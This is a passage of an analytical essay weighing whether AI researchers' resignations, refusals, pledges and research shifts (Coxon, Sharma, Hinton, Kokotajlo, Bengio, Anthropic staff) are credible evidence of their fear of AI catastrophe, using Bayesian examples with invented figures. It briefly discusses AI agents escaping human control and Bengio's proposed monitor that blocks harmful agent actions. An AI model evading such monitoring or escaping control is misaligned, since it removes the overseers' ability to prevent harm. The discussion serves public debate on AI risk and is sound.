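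People who don't fear AI also leave new jobs after a few months, but most would have waited for the shares. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left two months before his first shares vested. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, notes that accounts differ. The Daily Caller, a news site, dates his arrival to July, and some critics say he stayed only six weeks. If he arrived in July, his first shares were about four months away, and someone merely unhappy at work would have found it easier to give them up. In every account, he left with no Anthropic shares.

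What Anthropic had promised Coxon is not public, so the size of his loss is unclear, but it was probably large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that the company hoped to list on the stock market within weeks, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon also gave up his salary and any shares he would have earned by staying longer. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised his warning as vague but liked that he was "putting his money where his mouth is".

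Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, which complicates this. Keeping them could look like a credibility-undermining display, since someone who believes that OpenAI is gambling with people's lives might be expected to refuse its profits. But owning the shares is weak evidence of what he thinks of the company, because former employees can't always sell. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of shares that he considers overvalued. Coxon has also raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making AI models more capable, which would probably reduce the value of his shares, so he does not seem to be trying to raise their price.

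Attention is a more plausible rival motive. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* points out that Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything, had a Wikipedia article by the next day, and now has more careers to choose from. He told Wired that he might become an independent commentator on AI or work for an auditing or regulatory body. According to paddo, the Journal's story appeared 18 minutes before Coxon's posts, which suggests they agreed on the timing.

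The planning is very weak evidence about Coxon's sincerity, since a sincere person would also want publicity. Fame could have attracted someone insincere, but only if they expected it, and Coxon had little reason to. A colleague who resigned with a dark warning seven months earlier had reached a far smaller audience, so Coxon would have had to risk his shares on reaching many more people.

His conduct since then mostly fits his stated belief. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that he was still campaigning two months after resigning. At Stanford University, he called for limiting the training of new models to 5% of AI computing power, with an international agency to monitor the chips. He described political activism as "kind of cringe" but said it had become necessary.

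One of Coxon's answers fits less well. Asked what advice he would give students, he said that those with technical skills had about a year to contribute at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the work of improving itself. Someone who thinks these companies endanger everybody would be unlikely to send students to them. He may have meant that students should work on safety there, since he also called alignment the most pressing field of science. If he meant any technical work, the advice counts against his credibility.

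An outsider might also ask why someone with these fears spent three years making AI more powerful and joined Anthropic only in 2026. When TIME asked whether he regretted that work, Coxon replied "Definitely". He added that it takes time to absorb emotionally that there is "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong". His explanation is plausible, and the experiments on climate researchers suggest that audiences forgive people who have changed. It also means his resignation is evidence of what he believed in September 2026, not of a conviction he had held for years.

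Coxon objects more to the race between the companies than to any one of them. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners under pressure. He accused OpenAI's staff of failing to grasp the stakes, and Anthropic's of understanding them and racing anyway. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist whom Forlini quotes, objected that Coxon had revealed no specific wrongdoing. This is a fair criticism of him as a whistleblower, but he says he had seen no wrongdoing to reveal. His resignation supports the belief that the race could end in catastrophe. It also supports the belief that outside pressure is more useful than inside work, because he thinks that only governments acting together can slow the companies down.

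### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, after about two years there. He had led the team that researches safeguards against misuse and other dangers of AI. He wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril", and Lichtenberg counts his departure among those motivated by safety concerns.

The letter, which Sharma republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, is about more than AI. Immediately after the sentence about peril, he wrote that the danger came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many connected crises. He said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, hoped to study poetry, and looked forward to coaching and leading groups. He also wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in the company and in society.

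Sharma's resignation does not fit the risk claim especially well. His team had developed defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and he had helped deploy them. Someone who believed that AI might soon kill everyone would have a strong reason to continue that work, unless they thought it was useless or that somebody else would do it equally well. Sharma said neither, and was proud of what he had done. His resignation fits much better with his stated wish to work in a way that felt true to himself.

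His criticism of Anthropic is also hard to assess. He wrote that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" and mentioned two internal documents in which he had discussed the problem in detail, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. Outsiders can tell that an experienced safety researcher was uneasy about the company, but not what it did.

Sharma probably gave up less than Coxon in proportion to what he had earned, because after two years some of his shares had presumably vested. People were also leaving Anthropic for ordinary reasons at the time. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) mentions two researchers who left to "start something new", and a third, Dylan Scandinaro, who became head of preparedness at OpenAI. Scandinaro warned about AI more starkly in his announcement than Sharma did in his letter, referring to "extreme and even irrecoverable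 harm". He made the announcement as he was joining OpenAI to work on that danger.

Podcasts and news programmes then invited Sharma to appear, but he announced that he would enter a period of silence instead. This is good evidence of his honesty, because hardly anybody who had resigned for publicity would do that. However, it adds credibility only to the belief he stated, that the world faces many crises and he had to live differently. An outsider who cites him as a witness to the risk of extinction attributes to him a claim he didn't make in the letter.

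### Geoffrey Hinton's retirement

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, partly so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on his employer. He told The New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. He told the BBC that it was also time to retire, and that the good things he wanted to say about Google would be more credible if he didn't work there. On Twitter he denied that he had left in order to criticise Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

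His departure is therefore no evidence that he thought the company careless. It is only weak evidence that he believed the risk claim, since 75-year-olds often retire. If, to use invented figures, 25% of scientists his age who feared an AI catastrophe would retire in a given year, and 15% of those who didn't, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.7. An outsider who was 60% sure of his sincerity would then become about 71% sure. He also gave up little. He had been at Google for ten years, since it bought his small company, and he did not need the salary.

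Leaving Google did make Hinton's later statements easier to trust. A Google employee might play down the danger to protect the company, or play it up to make its products seem more capable. Once Hinton had left, listeners had less reason to suspect either. His resignation made him more credible mainly by removing this source of bias, and less by serving as a display.

Hinton's years of public warnings are better evidence of his sincerity than his resignation. A man who simply wanted to retire would not have spent the following years giving interviews about catastrophe. Hinton also said that part of him regretted his life's work. Because his reputation rests on that work, this comes close to a statement against interest, although a critic could answer that calling an invention dangerous is another way of calling it important.

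### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. The company was asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. A month later the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI abandoned them, and he kept the shares.

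His good luck doesn't weaken the evidence. He expected to lose the money when he refused, and that would have deterred someone who didn't feel strongly as much as a real loss. Few people would risk most of their wealth for a right they did not intend to use.

He refused to sign the agreement to protect his right to criticise OpenAI. He could have signed it and still warned, in general terms, that AI might cause human extinction. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI, which was his stated reason for leaving. He separately told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. The refusal is less direct evidence that he believed this estimate, because someone who merely resented a gagging clause, or thought OpenAI reckless about privacy, might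 also have declined to sign.

Kokotajlo's later work strengthens the case. He founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which AI development may end in human extinction. Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do similar work.

### Yoshua Bengio's change of research

Bengio was a university professor, so he had no job at an AI company to resign from. In 2023 he began to argue publicly that AI could escape human control, and he redirected his research towards preventing this. In June 2025 he announced LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk. Bengio gave up his post as scientific director of Mila, the AI institute he had founded, to concentrate on LawZero.

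LawZero's main project is a system that Bengio calls Scientist AI. Companies are trying to build agents, AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could supervise an agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was above a set limit. Bengio argues that because Scientist AI would have no goals, it would have no reason to deceive the people using it.

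Bengio mostly gave up the chance to start a well-funded company. His current post has its rewards, since he runs an organisation with tens of millions of dollars, has colleagues who share his concerns, and advises governments. But by 2025 investors were eager to back famous AI researchers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months. A researcher of Bengio's standing who mainly wanted money or a large laboratory would have done far better to start a company. Bengio also gave up the comfort of being proud of his earlier work, and has written about how hard he found it to accept that the research might do great harm.

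The content of the new research reveals more about a researcher's beliefs than what they give up to do it. A researcher who doesn't fear losing control of AI might well work on some kinds of safety, such as making chatbots more accurate, because customers want that too. But companies most want to sell agents, so a researcher has little reason to design AI without goals unless they think goals are dangerous. That choice is about as closely tied to the belief as eating the mushroom is, and it doesn't require a painful loss.

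Bengio has also worked on AI safety for more than three years. Someone can resign because of a bad week, but a researcher with only a passing enthusiasm for AI safety would probably have gone back to other work by now.

Other motives could still play a part. Bengio may enjoy the influence his warnings have brought him, and designing a new kind of AI is an interesting scientific problem. But he was already one of the most cited scientists in the world, so he hardly needed a new subject to get attention, and his warnings have exposed him to public disagreement with old colleagues such as LeCun.

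Yoshua Bengio's work at LawZero suggests he believes that AI agents could escape control and that people can still prevent it. He would be unlikely to devote the end of his career to this work if he put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, and he would have little reason to build anything if he put it at 99.99%, but the work fits a very wide range of estimates in between. Because LawZero is independent of the big companies, his work there also fits the belief that safety research is more useful outside them.

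### Giving money away

When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, he gave half of his share of the money to Water First, a charity that trains people in Indigenous communities in Canada to run their own water systems. The gift is not evidence of his fear that AI could kill everyone, because someone who thought AI harmless would have had just as much reason to make it.

The Anthropic co-founders' 80% pledge is a similar case involving billions of dollars. It covers the shares of all seven, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) reports that Clark has an estimated fortune of $23.3 billion after the company's stock market listing and that he can revoke the pledge. If he keeps the pledge and his fortune is almost entirely Anthropic shares, he will have about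 $4.7 billion left.

Amodei mentioned the pledge in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He put it in the part about jobs and the concentration of wealth, although the essay also covers AI systems that escape control and terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. He gave a percentage but did not list any causes.

The pledge's value as evidence about the risk claim depends on how many founders with no fear of extinction would promise the same, and many might. Since 2010 more than 200 very rich people, most of them with no connection to AI, have joined the Giving Pledge, a public promise to donate at least half of their wealth.

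Invented figures show the difference that the cause makes:

| What the founder does with most of the money | Probability if the founder fears extinction | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in sincerity, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises it to charity in general | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 67% |
| Gives it to research on AI safety | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | 86% |
| Gives it to a campaign to halt the training of more powerful AI | 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 97% |

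Giving money to safety research is a weaker display than giving it to a campaign to halt training, because the research can also help an AI company. It may make products more reliable, attract staff and persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary. The campaign, by contrast, would threaten the value of the founder's remaining shares.

The pledge also does not remove the founders' reason to exaggerate what AI can do. A founder who keeps a fifth of their shares still gains when the price rises, and one who wants to give a lot to charity has a reason to want the donated shares to be worth more too.

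Anthropic has separately promised, as a company, to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, describe it as one of the industry's plans to share its profits and help people whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund, again, is not aimed at preventing extinction, and the founders do not bear the cost alone. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes how the company's accounts record its charitable commitments as an expense, which its shareholders bear. Many of those shareholders presumably have no opinion about the risk claim.

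Ordinary employees have made firmer promises. In a discussion of the post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor reported a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, and an intention to donate most of the rest. A binding pledge shows commitment better than one the donor can revoke. But half was also the most that the contributor's employer would match, so the matching scheme may explain the amount. American law also allows such gifts to go to charities unrelated to AI safety, such as opera houses and food banks, so an outsider would have to see where the money went to judge whether it reflected concern about AI.

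Researchers who own no shares in their company should be more credible to outsiders who dismiss AI companies' warnings as hype. Inside a company, one contributor to the same discussion suggested, owning shares might help. A researcher could tell colleagues that slowing down would be bad for everyone's shares, including their own, and still argue that it was right. This would be a statement against interest only to an audience that agreed slowing down would lower the share price. A researcher who gives up shares to convince the public may therefore be less able to convince colleagues.

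Refusing money can be a display too. Anthropic invited several people who worried about AI risk to invest in its first round of funding, when investors valued the company at $1 billion. One of them later wrote online that they had declined because they did not want to contribute to the danger, or to suggest that they trusted the founders to be careful enough. The stake would now be worth an enormous amount, but in 2021 Anthropic was a new company with no product, and plenty of people would have turned down the shares as a bad investment. The strength of the evidence depends on what the person expected when they chose, so Kokotajlo's refusal is stronger. He expected a loss, although it never came, whereas nobody in 2021 could have been sure that declining the shares would mean one.

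### Ranking the acts

The table ranks the main acts by how much they should raise an outsider's confidence that the person believes the risk claim. The order is a matter of judgement, and the top three are close.

| Act | Belief it best supports | What the person gave up | Most plausible other motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio turns to safety and founds LawZero | AI agents could escape human control | The chance to raise far more money for a company | Influence, scientific interest |
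| Coxon leaves the industry before vesting | The race between AI companies could end in catastrophe | Salary and unvested shares | Attention, a new career |
| Kokotajlo refuses to sign OpenAI's agreement | OpenAI would not act responsibly | Nothing in the end, but he expected to lose about $1.7 million | Anger at the gagging clause |
| Hinton leaves Google | He could speak more freely outside | Very little | Retirement |
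| Anthropic's co-founders pledge 80% of their shares | Great wealth should not stay in a few hands | Billions of dollars each, if they keep the pledge | Reputation, general generosity |
| Sharma leaves to write | He could live by his values better elsewhere | Salary and later shares | A wish for a different life |

If the acts were ranked by personal sacrifice, Kokotajlo would come first, since he was ready to give up most of what he owned. Bengio would be near the bottom because he exchanged one distinguished post for another. He is at the top here because very few people would spend years designing AI without goals unless they thought that AI with goals was dangerous.

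Coxon ranks second because his resignation could more easily have had other causes. People do quit new jobs, and quitting made him famous. His resignation is still better evidence about extinction than Kokotajlo's, because he stopped doing the work he says is dangerous and did not resume it elsewhere. If the question were whether OpenAI could be trusted, Kokotajlo would clearly rank first. Sharma ranks last, but this is no criticism of him, because he never offered his resignation as proof of the risk claim.

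Coxon's place is also the least secure, because only a few months have passed. If he took a highly paid job building AI next year, outsiders would have good reason to reconsider why he left. People who resigned over safety have gone back to building AI before. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and presented their new company as the more responsible one (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). By the time Coxon resigned from Anthropic, it was one of the leading companies in the race he was warning about.

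## Researchers who state the risk and keep building AI

Coxon left Anthropic because he thought AI development could end in catastrophe. Several colleagues publicly said they shared his fear but stayed in their jobs. To an outsider, they may look like someone who praises blue mushrooms but refuses to eat one. Staying would then be a credibility-undermining display, something a believer would be unlikely to do.

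The outsider's argument against the researchers who stay has three steps:

1. Anyone who believed that AI could kill everyone would stop building it.
2. These researchers have not stopped.
3. So they do not believe it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second is clearly true of people who train more capable AI models, as Coxon did. It is less clearly true of Hubinger, who leads alignment research, or of his colleague Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight. But safety research also helps a company sell its products, so an outsider could reasonably say that everyone at Anthropic helps to build AI.

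The first premise is the weaker one. Millions of people sincerely believe smoking could kill them and still smoke. A researcher may likewise believe AI is dangerous and keep building it because of a mortgage, friends at the office or shares that haven't vested. Marks gave commercial pressure as one reason companies carry on, which explains their conduct but doesn't justify it. Some researchers, however, think staying is the right response to the danger.

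### Two arguments for staying

One argument is that a careful developer at the front of the field is better than a careless one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. He also says that a careful company can improve its rivals. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

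The LessWrong user RogerDearnaley illustrated the argument with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Someone might think that things have an 80% chance of going well if their own company builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. That person would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

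The bet also depends on how the company affects its rivals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company has a one in three chance of building powerful AI first. If its presence changes nothing else, the overall chance of a good outcome is (⅓ × 80%) + (⅔ × 60%), or about 67%, compared with 60% without it. But if the extra competition makes its rivals hurry, and the chance of a good outcome when one of them is first falls from 60% to 45%, the total is about 57%, and the company should have stayed out. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, but nobody can observe what its rivals would have done without it.

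This reasoning applies to a company, but a single researcher has far less influence on who wins. If Anthropic could easily replace a worried researcher, resigning would barely slow the company down, but staying would not make it much safer either.

The other argument is that safety researchers must work where the most capable systems are, because some dangers may appear only in those systems. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, since studying the AI models of the time for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". The argument is a good reason for Hubinger and Marks to stay, but a poor one for somebody in pretraining. It may also weaken, because Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees.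 If that access proves good enough, some safety researchers could do their work without joining the company.

Both arguments are convenient for people with interesting and very well-paid jobs, so an outsider has reason to suspect that self-interest has affected their judgement. But people can sincerely believe something that suits them.

### How much staying reveals

A researcher who fears extinction and accepts one of these arguments will probably stay, as will one who has no such fear and likes the job. Staying would therefore be good evidence of whether a researcher fears extinction only if many of those who fear it rejected both arguments.

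Suppose that 95% of the researchers who don't fear extinction stay for another year, and so do 95% of those who fear it but accept an argument for staying. Of those who fear it and reject the arguments, only 30% stay. The outsider starts out 60% sure that a researcher is sincere:

| Share of sincere researchers who accept an argument for staying | Sincere researchers who stay | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's confidence after seeing the researcher stay |
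|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.32 | 32% |
| Half | 62.5% | 0.66 | 50% |
| Nine in ten | 88.5% | 0.93 | 58% |

The last row is probably closest to the truth at Anthropic, because someone who feared extinction and rejected both arguments would have been unlikely to join. Coxon, who had no reason to flatter his former colleagues, similarly said that they understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves. An outsider who has never heard the arguments will assume something like the first row, and can reasonably lose a lot of confidence as a result.

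Someone who builds AI only for fear of careless competitors should welcome rules that bind those competitors too. Yet in 2024 Anthropic asked California legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, by removing powers to enforce it before any harm had occurred. A company that believed in the risks might still have thought the bill badly written, and Anthropic later said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Even so, the request is harder to reconcile with fear of a reckless race than building AI is. Amodei's 2026 proposals fit his stated belief better, since he wants the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk.

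Some of the researchers who keep building AI were discussing its risks before they had a product to sell. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. The record is strong evidence that he didn't invent the fear to promote a product, though it can't show how strongly he feels it now that he runs one of the leading companies.

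### Speaking up from inside

Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon on the night of the resignation. Marks then posted a thread, saying he was writing in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also said that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Anthropic, by contrast, told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, as paddo notes.

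Talking is usually a weak display because anybody can do it. But an employee who contradicts the company takes a risk that an outside commentator doesn't, and Anthropic was then hoping to list on the stock market within weeks. A critic can dismiss "our product could kill everyone" as a boast about the product's power, but it is much harder to see how an employee would attract customers or investors by saying that the company has no plan for controlling it. That admission comes close to a statement against interest, especially from someone who owns shares.

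Amodei's staff probably took only a modest risk by speaking, though. He had given a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, so they had little reason to expect punishment for a similar figure. Five days after Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." At a company where colleagues admire candour about the danger, an employee might even gain by speaking.

Hubinger's and Marks's statements are therefore weaker displays than Coxon's resignation, but stronger than a signature on the July letter asking for tools to slow AI development. Nolan reports more than 1,300 signatories, slightly more than other reports do, and a person who signs with that many colleagues runs little personal risk. Hubinger and Marks each wrote under their own names that their employer could not yet do what it needed to do to be safe.

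### Why people dislike hypocrites

An outsider who accepts that these researchers are sincere may still dislike them for doing what they warn against. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand proposed that a person who condemns a wrong gives the impression of not committing it, and that people dislike hypocrites more for creating this false impression than for failing to live up to a principle.

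They tested the idea in five experiments. In the first, 619 people read four short stories about doping on a track team, cheating on a take-home chemistry exam, missing a deadline on a team project, and infidelity. The researchers varied whether the main character condemned the behaviour and whether readers learned how that character behaved. Readers thought better of a character who condemned the wrong only when they knew nothing about the character's own conduct.

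In the next two experiments, participants were more convinced that a character was good when the character condemned a wrong than when the character directly claimed to behave well, and they judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who lied about their own conduct. The fourth experiment, which is the most relevant to AI researchers, included "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. In the fifth experiment, confessing to an unrelated wrong did not help hypocrites.

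Hubinger and Marks were open about where they work, and Marks explained why companies keep building. If they are hypocrites, they are honest ones, so people should not think much worse of them. But Jordan and her colleagues measured what people thought of a character, not whether they came to share the character's moral view. Listeners may like a smoker who says that smoking kills and still think smoking can't be very dangerous.

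The Solarize experiments are more relevant to this question. Readers who had overheard what an ambassador privately thought of solar panels cared much less about whether the ambassador had bought any.

Coxon supplied evidence of this kind about his former colleagues, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. His account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than overhearing them, but Hubinger and Marks then confirmed it in public. An outsider who believes all three has less need to judge the researchers' fears by whether they resign. Audiences may also excuse researchers for keeping the job if their work seems to require it, much as they were more willing to excuse a climate scientist for flying than for having a house that wastes energy.

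### Anthropic's six-week delay

Staying also gives people some power to slow AI development, and Anthropic's leaders used it in November 2026. Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no accident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research on making future models more capable.

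Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its calculation slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development.

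How strongly the delay shows belief depends on what Anthropic's leaders expected to lose. Lifland's estimate suggests that they gave up very little in the race to powerful AI. They may have given up more in sales if customers have to wait longer for the next product. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post that cites Reuters, that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. The leaders could not have counted on that rise when they decided on the delay, but it will encourage anyone who suspects that caution is good for business.

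A company with no fear of extinction might also accept a six-week delay to impress legislators or protect a valuable product from thieves, but it would be very unlikely to accept a year's delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. If he is right about the danger, Anthropic's leaders are doing far too little. Their small step is still weak evidence that they share some of his fear, and the staff moves add to that evidence.

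Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay is real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used the time for later training stages anyway. A third replied that a whistleblower would expose a fake delay. The embedded evaluators could offer a better check if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would convince him, so outsiders can't tell whether he is keeping the promise. Worried researchers could make themselves easier to judge by saying in advance what would make them resign. If that happened and they stayed, it would be a much clearer credibility-undermining display.

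### The many who stay and the few who leave

Far more people have stayed at AI companies than have left in protest. Henrich's model gives some reason to expect this to make the few who left less persuasive, because unbelievers who don't perform a practice make disbelief more credible. But this effect comes from people who deny the belief and act accordingly. LeCun does both, since he plays down the danger and runs an AI company. Hubinger also helps to run one, in a sense, but he tells the public that the danger is real. Because people on both sides of the argument build AI, running a company doesn't reveal much about LeCun's beliefs either.

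Colleagues who stay and say nothing are harder to interpret. They may agree with Coxon and fear for their careers, or they may think he is wrong. Thousands of people with similar information have neither resigned nor spoken out, and an outsider could reasonably take this as slight evidence that most of them are less worried than Coxon.

Colleagues who stay and speak may help the person who left. By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's. In paddo's view, Coxon's post did better because people who still worked at the companies confirmed what he said. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke up after him. Paddo's explanation is plausible, because confirmation from inside makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as disgruntled. But a post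 that was spreading quickly would also have drawn more replies from colleagues, so its reach may partly explain the replies. Anger about data centres, which Lichtenberg emphasises, may also have helped the post spread.

Coxon and Amodei agree about much of the danger but disagree about what to do. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on making AI models more capable might be needed, while Amodei wrote that slowing down "does not mean halting model training". Researchers who keep building AI have much the same information as Coxon, so their decision weakens the case for a ban much more than it weakens the claim that AI is dangerous.

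## From believing the researcher to believing the risk

An outsider could be certain that Coxon, Hubinger and Marks mean every word and still think that AI will not kill anyone. For a researcher's resignation to win the outsider over to the risk claim, and to get them to do something about it, all of the following has to be true:

1. The outsider notices the act.
2. The outsider sees that it reveals what the researcher believes.
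3. The outsider concludes that the researcher is sincere.
4. The outsider had doubted the researcher's sincerity, not their judgement.
5. The outsider takes sincere experts to be usually right.
6. The outsider comes to accept the risk claim.
7. The outsider acts on it.

Some people drop out at each step. If 80% of those who reached each step completed it, only about 21% of outsiders would get to the end. Most of the losses probably happen in the second half of the list.

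### Noticing the act and seeing what it reveals

Most outsiders never hear about an AI researcher's resignation. Lichtenberg explains Coxon's unusual reach partly by information cascades, in which people see that many others have endorsed a belief and copy them instead of weighing their own evidence. A cascade can start almost by chance, for instance because a website's algorithm shows an early post to a lot of people. So the displays that outsiders notice aren't necessarily the most revealing. Bengio's change of research is probably better evidence of belief than Coxon's resignation, but it attracted much less attention. This does little harm to the argument, since a display that reaches people by luck can still persuade them, but it does mean that the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

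Some outsiders will notice the act and see nothing revealing in it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes why AI companies struggle to sound honest. If they say that future AI could be vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it, and critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. Hubinger's statement met this reaction, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took it for a communications blunder or for deliberate scaremongering before Anthropic's stock market listing. The marketing explanation is much weaker for Coxon, who left with no Anthropic shares to promote. An outsider who knows this can reasonably become almost certain that he is sincere, as in the earlier invented example, where the outsider's confidence rose from 60% to 94%.

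### Doubting sincerity or doubting judgement

A resignation can do little to convince people of a risk if they already thought the researcher was honest. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that Coxon is sincere and well-intentioned, and says that many employees of the leading companies share his views. Lambert still considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he thinks AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure or with biological weapons are worth debating.

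The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also accepts that the researchers believe their warnings. He guesses that they got their beliefs from a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it. He doesn't believe that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own. More resignations would not change his mind, because he doesn't doubt the researchers' sincerity.

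The general public may be different from Lambert and Newport, who both know a lot about computing. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to care about AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A researcher who gives up money might win over some of the people who distrust developers' motives. But someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may readily believe an employee who says so, even one who has sacrificed nothing.

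### How far the risk estimate moves

Suppose an outsider doubts the researcher's sincerity, and the resignation removes that doubt. How much more confident should the outsider now be that the danger is real?

The numbers in this example are invented. Before hearing from any researcher, the outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk claim is true. The outsider assumes a researcher would have a 30% chance of sincerely believing the claim if it is true, and a 15% chance if it is false. So sincere belief is twice as likely if the claim is true, but researchers often miss a real danger and sometimes fear one that isn't real.

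Imagine 1,000 such situations. The danger is real in 100 of them, and the researcher believes in it in 30 of those. The danger is not real in the other 900, and the researcher believes in it in 135 of those. If the outsider knew that the researcher was sincere, the chance that the danger was real would be 30 out of 165, or 18.2%. If the outsider knew that she was pretending, the chance would be 70 out of 835, or 8.4%.

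In practice, the outsider is somewhere in between and has to average the two figures:

P(risk claim true) = P(sincere) × 18.2% + P(not sincere) × 8.4%

When the researcher has only made a statement, and the outsider is 60% sure that she means it, the outsider's belief in the danger is 14.3%. Her resignation raises the outsider's confidence in her sincerity by 34 points, to 94%, but raises belief in the danger by about 3 points, to 17.6%. Further sacrifices could not raise that belief above 18.2%, the level it reaches when the outsider is certain she is sincere.

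The answer changes a great deal with the two probabilities:

| Probability that a researcher sincerely believes the risk claim | Outsider 60% sure she is sincere | Outsider 94% sure | Outsider certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 if it is true, 0.1 if it is false | 24% | 34% | 36% |
| 0.3 if it is true, 0.15 if it is false | 14.3% | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| 0.3 whether it is true or false | 10% | 10% | 10% |

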